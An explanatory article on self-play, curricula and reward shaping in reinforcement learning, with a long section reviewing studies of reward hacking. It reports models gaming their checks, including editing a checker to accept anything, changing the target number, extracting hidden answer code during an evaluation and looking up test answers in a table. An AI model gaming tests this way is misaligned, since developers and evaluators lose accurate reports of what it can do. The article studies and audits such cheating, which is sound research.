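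The solver's reward can be exact because running the program shows whether a prediction is right, but the proposer's reward is only a proxy for whether its tasks teach the solver something useful. Suppose the proposer writes a program that scrambles a long number and prints the remainder after division by 4. The program prints the same output on every run, so the verifier accepts the task. If the solver can't follow the scrambling, it guesses correctly a quarter of the time, and with 8 attempts the proposer earns 0.65 on average, almost exactly the highest average possible. The coin-flip task misled scoring rules in the same way, but here training also teaches the proposer to produce such tasks.

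### Convoluted theorems in Lean

Bailey and colleagues studied this problem in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. They wanted to prove as many as possible of 3,323 theorems, ranging from school to undergraduate level. They used three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model already trained to write Lean proofs.

- The proposer sees a theorem that the solver hasn't yet proved and writes a simpler one that should help with it.

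- The solver makes 8 attempts at every original theorem and every new one. It learns from the correct proofs of theorems that it solves at most half the time.

- The guide gives each new theorem a score. It doesn't learn during self-play.

The proposer's reward is 1 − s times the guide's score. It is 0 if the solver never succeeds, or if the theorem's success rate is among the highest 30% in the batch. The guide's score is

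max(0, relevance + (2 − complexity) + (1 − redundancy))

where relevance runs from 0 to 5, complexity from 0 to 4, and redundancy is 1 if the theorem contains unnecessary assumptions. Any theorem with a complexity of 3 or 4 scores 0. A directly useful theorem with relevance 4, complexity 1 and no redundancy scores 6. The same theorem buried in unrelated alternatives would score nothing.

Without the guide, the proposer learned to write long, tangled statements. More than 80% eventually ended in several claims joined by "or", compared with fewer than 10% of the original theorems, and their conclusions grew to nearly ten times the usual length. For one theorem about the sides of a triangle, the guided proposer wrote a version that assumed an order for the side lengths, a step the full proof needs, while the unguided proposer wrote a convoluted list of alternatives. The unguided proposer's statements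 gave the solver many more theorems it could sometimes prove, but didn't help it prove more of the original ones.

The full method consistently beat plain reinforcement learning on the original theorems. Bailey and colleagues fitted curves to estimate where each method would level off, and the full method's estimated limit was 7% higher. Plain reinforcement learning did not solve 1,346 of the theorems in 4 million attempts, while the full method solved nearly 10% of these after 8 million. The small model eventually solved more theorems than a related model with 671 billion parameters. That comparison favours the small model, which had trained on these theorems and made more than a thousand attempts at each, while the large one made four.

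Most of the gain over plain reinforcement learning didn't depend on the guide. The estimated limit was 67.1% with the guide and 65.5% without it, and the fitting error alone is about 1.1 points. Showing the proposer an unsolved theorem mattered more. When the proposer wrote theorems on any subject, without a target or a guide, the solver did no better than under plain reinforcement learning, although many of the new theorems were suitably difficult.

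Bailey and colleagues also tried leaving the proposer untrained, as the theorem-proving system AlphaProof does, so that it could not learn to exploit its reward. Their solver beat plain reinforcement learning, but it soon mastered the kinds of theorem the fixed proposer could write and ended up performing worse than both versions with a trained proposer.

The solver can also cause self-play to fail. Training with CISPO, a method related to GRPO, quickly made the solver's proofs nearly identical across attempts. It then solved most theorems either every time or never. The proposer gets no reward in either case, so it had little to learn from, and self-play gave no improvement over CISPO alone.

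### Filtering out bad tasks

Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Survive or Collapse*, argue that collapse depends mainly on which tasks enter training and less on the rewards. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model to predict the output of Python programs that it wrote itself. A filter ran each program twice and admitted it only if it finished without an error and gave the same output both times. With the filter off, any program in a readable format could enter.

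They also varied both rewards. The solver earned reward either for matching the program's real output or for agreeing with its other answers, of which there were 16 per question. The proposer earned 1 minus the solver's accuracy, measured against either the real output or the output the proposer had claimed. The table gives the accuracy of seven combinations in Python and in a small artificial language.

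| Proposer's reward uses | Solver's reward uses | Filter | Python | Artificial language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real output | Real output | On | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| Real output | Agreement | On | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Claimed output | Agreement | On | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Real output | Real output | Off | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Claimed output | Real output | Off | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| Real output | Agreement | Off | 0.002 | 0.38 |
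| Claimed output | Agreement | Off | 0.007 | 0.18 |
| Before training | | | 0.14 | 0.53 |

In Python, the model learned with the filter under all three combinations of rewards. Without the filter, it ended far below its starting accuracy under all four combinations. Even an exact check against the real output didn't help, because the proposer wrote programs whose output depended on things such as Python's random ordering of some data, so that output could differ from one run to the next.

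The artificial language has 15 operations on whole numbers, and every valid program has exactly one output. In this language, removing the filter did no clear harm when the solver's reward used that output. The test had only 150 questions, so the standard error is about 4 points, and accuracies of 0.50 and 0.58 are both consistent with no change from 0.53. When the solver's reward used agreement, accuracy still fell, to 0.38 and 0.18.

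Agreement fails as a reward because it favors popular answers, right or wrong. If 12 of the 16 answers are the same, each of those earns 0.75, while an answer that appears only once earns 0.06. GRPO therefore makes the popular answer more common until all 16 agree. Every answer then earns 1, so the model learns nothing more from the question. In Python without the filter, the gap between the solver's reward and its true accuracy reached nearly 1, the maximum, within about 200 steps.

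This collapse came sooner when the proposer's reward used the real output, a result Pu and colleagues call the Grounded Proposer Paradox. They explain that such a proposer writes cleaner programs, on which the solver's answers agree more easily, whether or not they are right. There may be another cause. Under the reward formula, a proposer whose reward depends on the real output gets the most reward when the solver is wrong, so it may steer training towards questions on which the solver's answers agree but are wrong.

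The experiments don't distinguish between these explanations. The first is hard to reconcile with the filter, which also makes programs cleaner but prevents collapse. The effect is only on how fast the runs collapsed in Python, where both ended near zero. In the artificial language, the proposer with access to the real output ended with the better result, 0.38 against 0.18.

Pu and colleagues then let a fraction of the rejected programs through the filter, using agreement for the solver and claimed outputs for the proposer. Accuracy was 0.67 when the filter admitted none of these programs, 0.65 when it admitted 20%, and 0.004 when it admitted 40%. In another test, they kept the filter strict for 150 steps and then admitted 5%. Accuracy at step 500 was 0.48, compared with 0.69 under the strict filter. Some of this drop may be ordinary variation between runs, because a run that admitted 5%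 from the beginning kept an accuracy of 0.67.

Late in training, the strict filter admitted fewer than 1% of the proposer's programs to the pool of training tasks, and learning stalled once the solver had exhausted the old tasks. Admitting more bad programs didn't help. Pu and colleagues recommend adding tasks from outside.

### Repairing the reward or filtering the tasks

Bailey and colleagues attribute the problem to the proposer's reward, while Pu and colleagues say that filtering tasks matters more than improving rewards. The two groups were largely studying different failures. Lean can check a proof of any well-formed statement, so a filter like Pu and colleagues' would have admitted the convoluted theorems. These theorems had valid proofs, and although the solver learned little from them, it still improved. The random Python programs had no stable answer, and training on them destroyed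 abilities the model already had. Filtering for valid tasks prevents this damage in Python, but it isn't enough to make the tasks useful.

The two remedies also act at different times. A low score from the guide discourages the proposer from writing similar theorems in future, but the solver still trains on the theorem that was scored. A filter removes a bad task before the solver trains on it, and designers can combine it with a guide.

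Jana and colleagues' method, GASP, filters the proposer's questions by difficulty and directs the proposer toward a fixed set of hard questions. They began with 601 programming-contest questions and kept 146 that several trained models had failed in all of 100 attempts. The proposer sees one of these "goalposts" and writes an easier version, which the system accepts if the solver succeeds 30% to 70% of the time. It then writes a harder version of its own question without seeing the goalpost again, and the system accepts this one if the solver succeeds 10% to 50% of the time. The system also rejects questions that closely resemble earlier ones.

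On 216 later contest questions, the trained model solved 33.7% within 20 attempts. The released Absolute Zero model, which started from the same base model, solved 31.2%, and a model trained on real contest questions solved 33.1%. The lead over Absolute Zero is only five or six questions, and Jana and colleagues chose which saved version of their model to report by its score on these same questions. The goalposts are better evidence, because three training runs together solved 11 of the 146 and Absolute Zero solved none, although one saved version often solved a question that the next could not. Without the step that rejects similar questions, results varied much more between runs, because in some runs the proposer kept writing nearly the same question.

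*CompassPlay* (2026) replaces the difficulty reward with an estimate of how much a task would help. Training on a task pushes the solver's parameters in some direction g, and training on a set of reference problems would push them in a direction g_ref. To a first approximation, a small step of size η along the task's direction reduces the error on the reference problems by η⟨g, g_ref⟩, where the brackets stand for the inner product. That number also grows with the length of g, so the proposer's reward keeps only the angle between the two directions:

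cos(g, g_ref) = ⟨g, g_ref⟩ / (‖g‖ ‖g_ref‖)

Two tasks with the same success rate can now earn different rewards. In a test with Absolute Zero's programming tasks, the reference set was 32 mathematics problems that the proposer never saw. Average accuracy was 58.4% on programming and 50.4% on mathematics, compared with 56.9% and 47.7% under the difficulty reward, over three runs each. The mathematics scores varied by almost 3 points between runs, so that gain is uncertain. The difficulty reward did not improve mathematics accuracy over leaving the proposer's role untrained, which scored 48.0% in a single run.

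The proposer could also exploit the new reward. In a test on Bailey and colleagues' theorems, the reference was the solver's proof of a theorem that the proposer could see. The proposer could match the direction of that proof most easily by writing the same theorem again, and by round 75, 96% of the eligible proposals were near-copies, many with only the names changed. *CompassPlay* then multiplied the reward by 1 minus the share of words and symbols that the two statements had in common, which kept copying below 0.5%. With this correction, the solver had proved 2,031 theorems after 150 rounds, compared with 2,010 under the difficulty reward. It reached 2,010 with 40% less computation, but each method was run only once.

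SOAR, another recent method, measures usefulness directly by training a copy of the solver on each group of proposed tasks and testing that copy on reference problems. This leaves less room for a misleading estimate but takes a lot of compute. In *CompassPlay*'s reconstruction of SOAR, 20 steps used more compute than 200 steps with the angle-based reward.

### What to check during training

Designers can't judge a proposer's tasks by its reward, because a proposer that has learned to exploit the reward scores well. They also can't rely on the number of tasks at a suitable difficulty, which rose in Bailey and colleagues' experiment as the theorems got worse.

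1. Read tasks from every stage of training, next to the problems they should help with. Bailey and colleagues developed the guide's scoring rules this way, by looking for flaws in the theorems from a long trial run. Thirty random tasks have a 96% chance of including at least one example of a fault that affects 10% of them. Simple counts help between readings, such as the average length of a task or how often it contains "or".

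2. Record what share of proposals are valid before the filter removes the rest, and test the filter itself. If a program prints one of two values at random, two runs agree half the time, so the filter admits half of such programs. Five runs would all agree only 6% of the time.

3. If the solver's reward depends on agreement, compare it with the correct answers on a sample of tasks. When Pu and colleagues' filter admitted 5% of the bad programs, the gap between reward and accuracy in training rose from 0.16 to 0.44, while accuracy on the test questions barely changed. The gap therefore gave an early warning.

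4. Measure how similar new tasks are to earlier ones and to any examples the proposer sees. Replace all names with standard ones first, or a renamed copy may pass as new. For tasks that the proposer acts out, plot where it stops, which is how Sukhbaatar and colleagues found that their worm preferred one direction.

5. Test the solver regularly on fixed problems that the proposer can't influence, and report each type separately. When the filter admitted 40% of the bad programs, the average over several kinds of test was still slightly above its starting value, 0.33 against 0.31, although accuracy at predicting outputs had fallen almost to zero. Run the same test on a solver that has had equal computing time but no proposer, and choose which version of the model to keep using a different set of problems.

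## Does an unchanged reward keep the task unchanged?

The argument for leaving the reward unchanged is that an agent trained on the designers' own success criterion will do what they specified. This argument has four premises, and each fails for at least one of the methods described so far.

1. The success criterion is untouched. This fails if relabeling code checks where the box ended up but not whether the glass broke, if a hierarchy pays its lower level for reaching subgoals, or if a solver earns reward for agreeing with its own other answers.

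2. Training ends on the situations the designers care about. A curriculum that keeps choosing icy roads never gets there, and neither does self-play in which the agent meets only opponents like itself.

3. The agent's value estimates are right on average. Hindsight relabeling makes them too high for actions that work by luck.

4. The agent gets close to the best possible policy. A staged curriculum can stall, and a hierarchy can learn the best policy for each part but a poor one for the whole.

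If all four hold, the agent earns nearly the highest possible average reward in the situations where the designers will use it. The policy may still not meet the task specification, because a high average can hide failure in every rare situation, as with the mouse that always runs to the corner. The success criterion can also be wrong even if no one has changed it.

An agent that always starts the 20-choice lock at the first choice has the right criterion, the right situations and unbiased estimates, but its policy stays far from the best one. Curricula, relabeling, subgoals and self-play can bring an agent closer to the best policy, but they may introduce the wrong criterion, the wrong situations or biased estimates.

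### What potential-based shaping already guarantees

Any kind of shaping changes the reward, but potential-based shaping does so harmlessly. Over an attempt of T steps, the added rewards cancel in pairs:

Σ γ^t [γΦ(s_{t+1}) − Φ(s_t)] = γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_0)

If the final state has a potential of 0, only −Φ(s_0) is left, and that doesn't depend on the agent's actions. So every policy's expected return shifts by the same amount. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) notes that the ranking of policies stays the same however wrong the potential is.

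The cancellation doesn't depend on what the agent can observe, so potential-based shaping doesn't change the best policy even for the car that can't detect ice. A curriculum may change it. Leaving the reward unchanged is therefore safer than adding a bonus like the one in the bicycle task, but not safer than potential-based shaping.

Designers do have to set the potential to 0 when an attempt ends. Müller and Kudenko (2025) point out in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that this includes attempts cut short by a time limit. Suppose reaching a goal earns 1, there is no discounting, and the potential is 0 at the start and 0.9 one step from the goal. The last step works 80% of the time and otherwise ends the attempt, so taking it earns 0.8 on average. If the designers forget to set the potential to 0 when time runs out, an agent earns more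 by waiting beside the goal, because it keeps the 0.9.

The guarantee also doesn't cover whether an agent will find the best policy. In *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization*, Gupta, Chandak and colleagues (2023) proved that potential-based shaping leaves the expected policy gradient unchanged and can make estimates of it noisier. In the lock, for example, a batch without a success doesn't change the policy if the reward is unshaped. With shaping, the remaining rewards of a failed attempt are no longer all 0, so the batch moves the policy in a more or less random direction, unless the algorithm subtracts the average return for each state.

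Gupta and colleagues cite an earlier proof that, for Q-learning, potential-based shaping has the same effect as starting with different value estimates. Whether shaping helps therefore depends on the starting estimates. Müller and Kudenko tested this in a 25-by-25 grid, with the optimal value function as the potential. With this potential, the best move always earns a shaped reward of 0, and every other move earns less. The agent learned quickly when its estimates started at 0. When they all started at 1 or at −1, it hadn't learned a stable route after 100,000 steps. If the estimates start too high, the agent has to try every move before it can tell which is best, and if they start too low, it may keep repeating the first poor move it tried.

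Neural networks add further errors. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (2023) says that choices about the network and exploration keep agents from reaching the true optimum in reasonable time. Like potential-based shaping, leaving the reward unchanged preserves which policy is best but doesn't ensure that the agent learns it.

Supplying the potential may be getting easier, because the guarantee still holds if the potential changes during training. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping* uses this to keep improving a potential with guidance from a vision-language model, which can interpret images.

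### Shaping and the alternatives on the same task

Few studies have compared shaping with a curriculum, relabeling or self-play on the same task, and most of those comparisons are side experiments. *Effectiveness of Curriculum Learning Depends on Reward Sparsity and Competing Optima* (2026) gives a reason to expect mixed results. In its mathematical model of an agent that has to intercept a target, a curriculum hardly helped when informative rewards were frequent, but the agent sometimes couldn't learn without one when such rewards were rare.

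Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, tested the extreme case, a graph-search problem that their language model at first could not solve at all. Methods that used denser rewards, encouraged varied answers or assigned credit more precisely all failed to produce a single success. Adding easier problems to the training set, without changing the learning algorithm, eventually led the model to solve the hard ones. The result comes from one task, and they had to write their own versions of several rival methods because the official code was unavailable.

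Changing the tasks also beat shaping in two other studies. *ROI-Constrained Bidding via Curriculum-Guided Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2022) trained agents to bid for advertising. A curriculum of two easier stages followed by the real problem did better than expert-designed shaping and a bonus for surprising outcomes. Both of those did worse than the plain sparse reward. *Ecological Reinforcement Learning* (2020) used tasks in which the environment never resets. Making the environment easier led to effective learning more consistently than rewarding the agent for approaching its goal or for handling a useful object. Neither result shows that potential-based shaping would have done worse than changing the tasks.

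The best reward can depend on whether the agent uses relabeling. In Andrychowicz and colleagues' experiments, a robot arm didn't solve its tasks with any distance-based reward. On the tasks in *Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning*, agents with relabeling could learn from dense rewards but learned best from sparse ones. Without relabeling, dense rewards were usually easier to learn from. The paper suggests that sparse rewards are easier for the value function to predict, because it only has to separate success from failure, and that dense rewards push the agent towards one particular strategy.

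Other researchers combine shaping with a curriculum. In *Learning to Navigate in Cities Without a Map* (2018), an agent had to come within 100 metres of a series of destinations. Rewarding it while it was still far away helped a lot, but the researchers preferred a curriculum because they feared that the agent would follow the rising reward and never learn to read the description of its destination. They kept some early reward within 200 metres of the destination because the task was hard to learn without it.

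*VLA-RL* (2025) used a curriculum and a dense reward to train a robot policy on a set of simulated tasks. The policy succeeded 90.2% of the time with both, 88.0% without the curriculum and 85.8% without the dense reward. Lowering the randomness of the policy's actions, an ordinary training setting, reduced success as much as removing the dense reward did. In *Dexterous Pre-grasp Manipulation for Human-like Functional Categorical Grasping* (2023), a robot hand trained without a curriculum succeeded about half the time. Removing the part of the reward that guided how the hand handled objects made learning much slower and less stable.

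*AtomicRL* (2026) steadily reduces its added reward during training, as Bansal and colleagues did with their wrestlers. It found that dense rewards helped while a robot policy rarely succeeded, but could later steer it away from finishing the task. In its tests, rewarding whole subtasks worked better than rewarding every bit of progress.

These studies suggest that a curriculum is most useful before the agent's first success, and that it works well alongside shaping. But most of them report only agents' task scores, so they can't show whether either approach leads to unwanted behaviour that the score doesn't measure.

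### When a pass isn't a success

Methods that make success easier to reach can also make a false success easier to reach. Suppose a fault in the lock's sensor makes a hard knock at the last choice register as an opening. An agent that starts at the first choice and guesses reaches the last choice about once in 524,288 attempts, so it is unlikely to discover the knock or the correct choice. An agent that practises backwards starts at the last choice. If it picks at random between left, right and knocking, it is as likely to earn its first reward by knocking as by opening the lock.

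Potential-based shaping doesn't prevent this, because it preserves the best policies for the wrong reward just as it does for the right one.

Most of the recent evidence comes from language models whose answers are checked by a program. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, studied 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software faults, each with tests and a reference repair. When Claude Sonnet 4 tried to cheat, a repair that behaved differently from the reference passed the tests in 22.4% of the tasks. With the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5, this rose to 57.8%. A different repair isn't always wrong. On cases that the fault report described, the cheating repairs differed from the reference in only 8.2% and 21.8% of the tasks, respectively.

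Rajan also examined 873 solutions from the training data of an open coding agent, all of which had passed their tests. A language model classified 6.9% of them as wrong, though no person checked its classifications. One of these solutions detected the tests' random numbers and looked up the answers in a table.

False successes can also distort the success rate, which many curricula use to choose tasks. In June, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes on half its attempts. The model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Its time horizon was about 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure, more than 270 hours if it counted as success, and 71 hours if attempts with cheating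 were excluded. METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

### Whether training makes false successes more common

In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) built a task where they could measure cheating exactly. A model has to combine given numbers to reach a target number, but it can also edit both the problem and the program that checks the answer. It earns reward whenever the check passes, and the researchers separately record whether it solved the original problem.

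Six of the eight models the researchers trained directly learned the real task and didn't cheat. The researchers then tried a common way of getting early successes, having models first imitate a stronger model's solutions. They kept about 15,600 solutions that had passed the check, of which 1.2% were cheats. After further training with the reward, Qwen2.5-7B cheated more than 96% of the time, almost always by making the check accept anything. Llama 3.1 8B saw the same examples and hardly cheated.

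Qwen2.5-3B, one of the two models that cheated without such examples, changed the target to a number it could make. The model did its own hindsight relabeling, except that it collected the reward for the original goal.

The choice of verifier can cause this behaviour by itself. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave models descriptions of toy trains and asked for a rule that explains which ones go east, such as "trains with a red car". Some models listed the eastbound trains by name, which satisfied a verifier that checked only those trains. The researchers also trained two copies of a model in the same way except for the verifier. The copy trained with the simple verifier increasingly learned to list names, while the copy whose verifier renamed the trains before checking the rule did not. In tests of existing models, the researchers found 458 shortcuts in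 the harder half of the puzzles and 40 in the easier half.

Other studies found less harm. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 250 short programming tasks. Some runs based the reward on the tasks' original tests, about three per task, and others on a newer set of about 105 per task. Many wrong programs earned rewards under the original tests, but after 400 steps the two groups of models differed by only 0.2 percentage points on new tasks, and the share of false successes hadn't grown. Zhang's analysis suggests that the original tests were rewarding mistakes the model already made.

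The difference may come from how many problems a trick works on. Changing the checking program works on every problem in *Countdown-Code*, so each false success encourages cheating on all of them. In Zhang's largest category of false successes, all 55 wrong programs were different, so the model had no general trick to learn. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) tests this by varying how many problems share the same wrong answer, and reports that sharing can either suppress or amplify the behaviour.

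The verifier's accuracy matters too. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model trained with a weak grader kept scoring higher with that grader, while its score from a panel of stronger graders levelled off. With a more accurate grader, both scores rose. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) compared an overly lenient verifier with an exact one, and the lenient one reduced the true reward in every repeat of the experiment.

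### How a curriculum affects cheating

The order of tasks can change how soon cheating becomes common. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) ran 325 training runs in which small models worked on programming problems that contained a deliberate loophole. In one version, a model could write its own tests and pass those instead. They recorded when at least half of a model's answers were cheats.

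An easy-to-hard curriculum reached that point sooner than many other orders. Deng and colleagues suggest that this order groups the hard problems late in training, when correct answers are rare and compete little with cheating. Generating more answers per problem also made cheating happen sooner. If 0.1% of answers are cheats, a group of 16 includes at least one about 1.6% of the time, and a group of 64 about 6.2% of the time.

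The researchers used a simulator of the training process to choose four orders they expected to delay cheating. In real training runs, cheating became dominant 96.6% later on average with these orders than with the four ordinary ones. A curriculum can therefore slow cheating as well as speed it up, though these results come from models with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters and involve loopholes that were planted deliberately.

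Choosing tasks by success rate can also select tasks on which only cheating earns a reward. An impossible task normally has a learnability score of 0, so the algorithm drops it. But if the agent cheats successfully in 1 of 8 attempts, the measured score rises to 0.11, and the algorithm may keep the task.

### An audit in five steps

Suppose a company trains a language model to repair faulty programs that read invoices. The reward is 1 if the repaired program passes its tests and 0 otherwise. The model gets part of the correct repair as a hint, and the hints shrink as it improves. At the end of training, it succeeds in 84% of attempts. (All the figures in this example are invented.)

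1. *Score the agent on the original task with the original reward.* The company gives the model 400 new faults without hints, and it repairs 62% of them. The training figure was higher partly because many attempts still included a hint.

2. *Switch off the training aid and continue training.* The company trains two copies for another week, one with hints and one without. They reach 63% and 71%, a gap of about 2.4 standard errors. The hints were probably holding the model back, so the company keeps the copy that trained without them. With relabeling, the same step means training only on the original goals, and with a curriculum it means training only on the real mix of tasks.

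3. *Vary the hidden conditions.* The chosen copy passed on 284 of the 400 faults. The company runs those repairs again with different file names, dates and invoice layouts, after checking that the reference repairs still work. Only 232 pass, or 58% of the 400. The other 52 relied on details of the original test files. For a robot, designers could vary friction or the position of the goal, and report each condition separately.

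4. *Train an adversary.* The company trains a second model to find repairs that pass the tests but behave differently from the reference. It succeeds on 120 of the 400 faults. This shows where the tests are weak, though not whether the first model takes advantage of it. In a game, the adversary would be an opponent trained to beat the finished agent.

5. *Inspect successes by hand.* Of the 232 remaining repairs, 80 are for faults on which the adversary succeeded and 152 are for others. Staff read 40 from each group and find 12 wrong repairs in the first and 2 in the second. That suggests about 24 wrong repairs among the 80 and 8 among the 152, which leaves about 200 genuine ones. The true success rate is therefore about 50%, give or take 4 points for the small samples.

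The company still needs someone to check some of the answers independently, however closely it studies its training records. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) proves that these records give no advantage in detecting wrong answers that the verifier accepted. It also shows how developers can use the independent checks to correct the training.

Part of the audit can happen before training. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) recommends searching for inputs that a verifier wrongly accepts and comparing lenient and strict versions of the verifier. Zhang checked which of the untrained model's answers passed the original tests but failed the newer ones. These mismatches predicted fairly well which tasks would later reward wrong programs. Rajan's tests of the 49 software tasks cost only $14.36 in model usage fees.

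An early audit won't find every problem. *Avalon-M1* (2026) reports 305 fixes across 114 training environments during the run, although the environments had been checked before it started. In one environment, a program's edit history contained the correct solution.

The company should also run every new test on a correct repair before using the test as a reward, because in Rajan's study, 61.9% of the tests that a language model wrote to catch cheating also rejected the reference repair. The company needs new faults for its next audit, because it will have used the first 400 to improve the tests.
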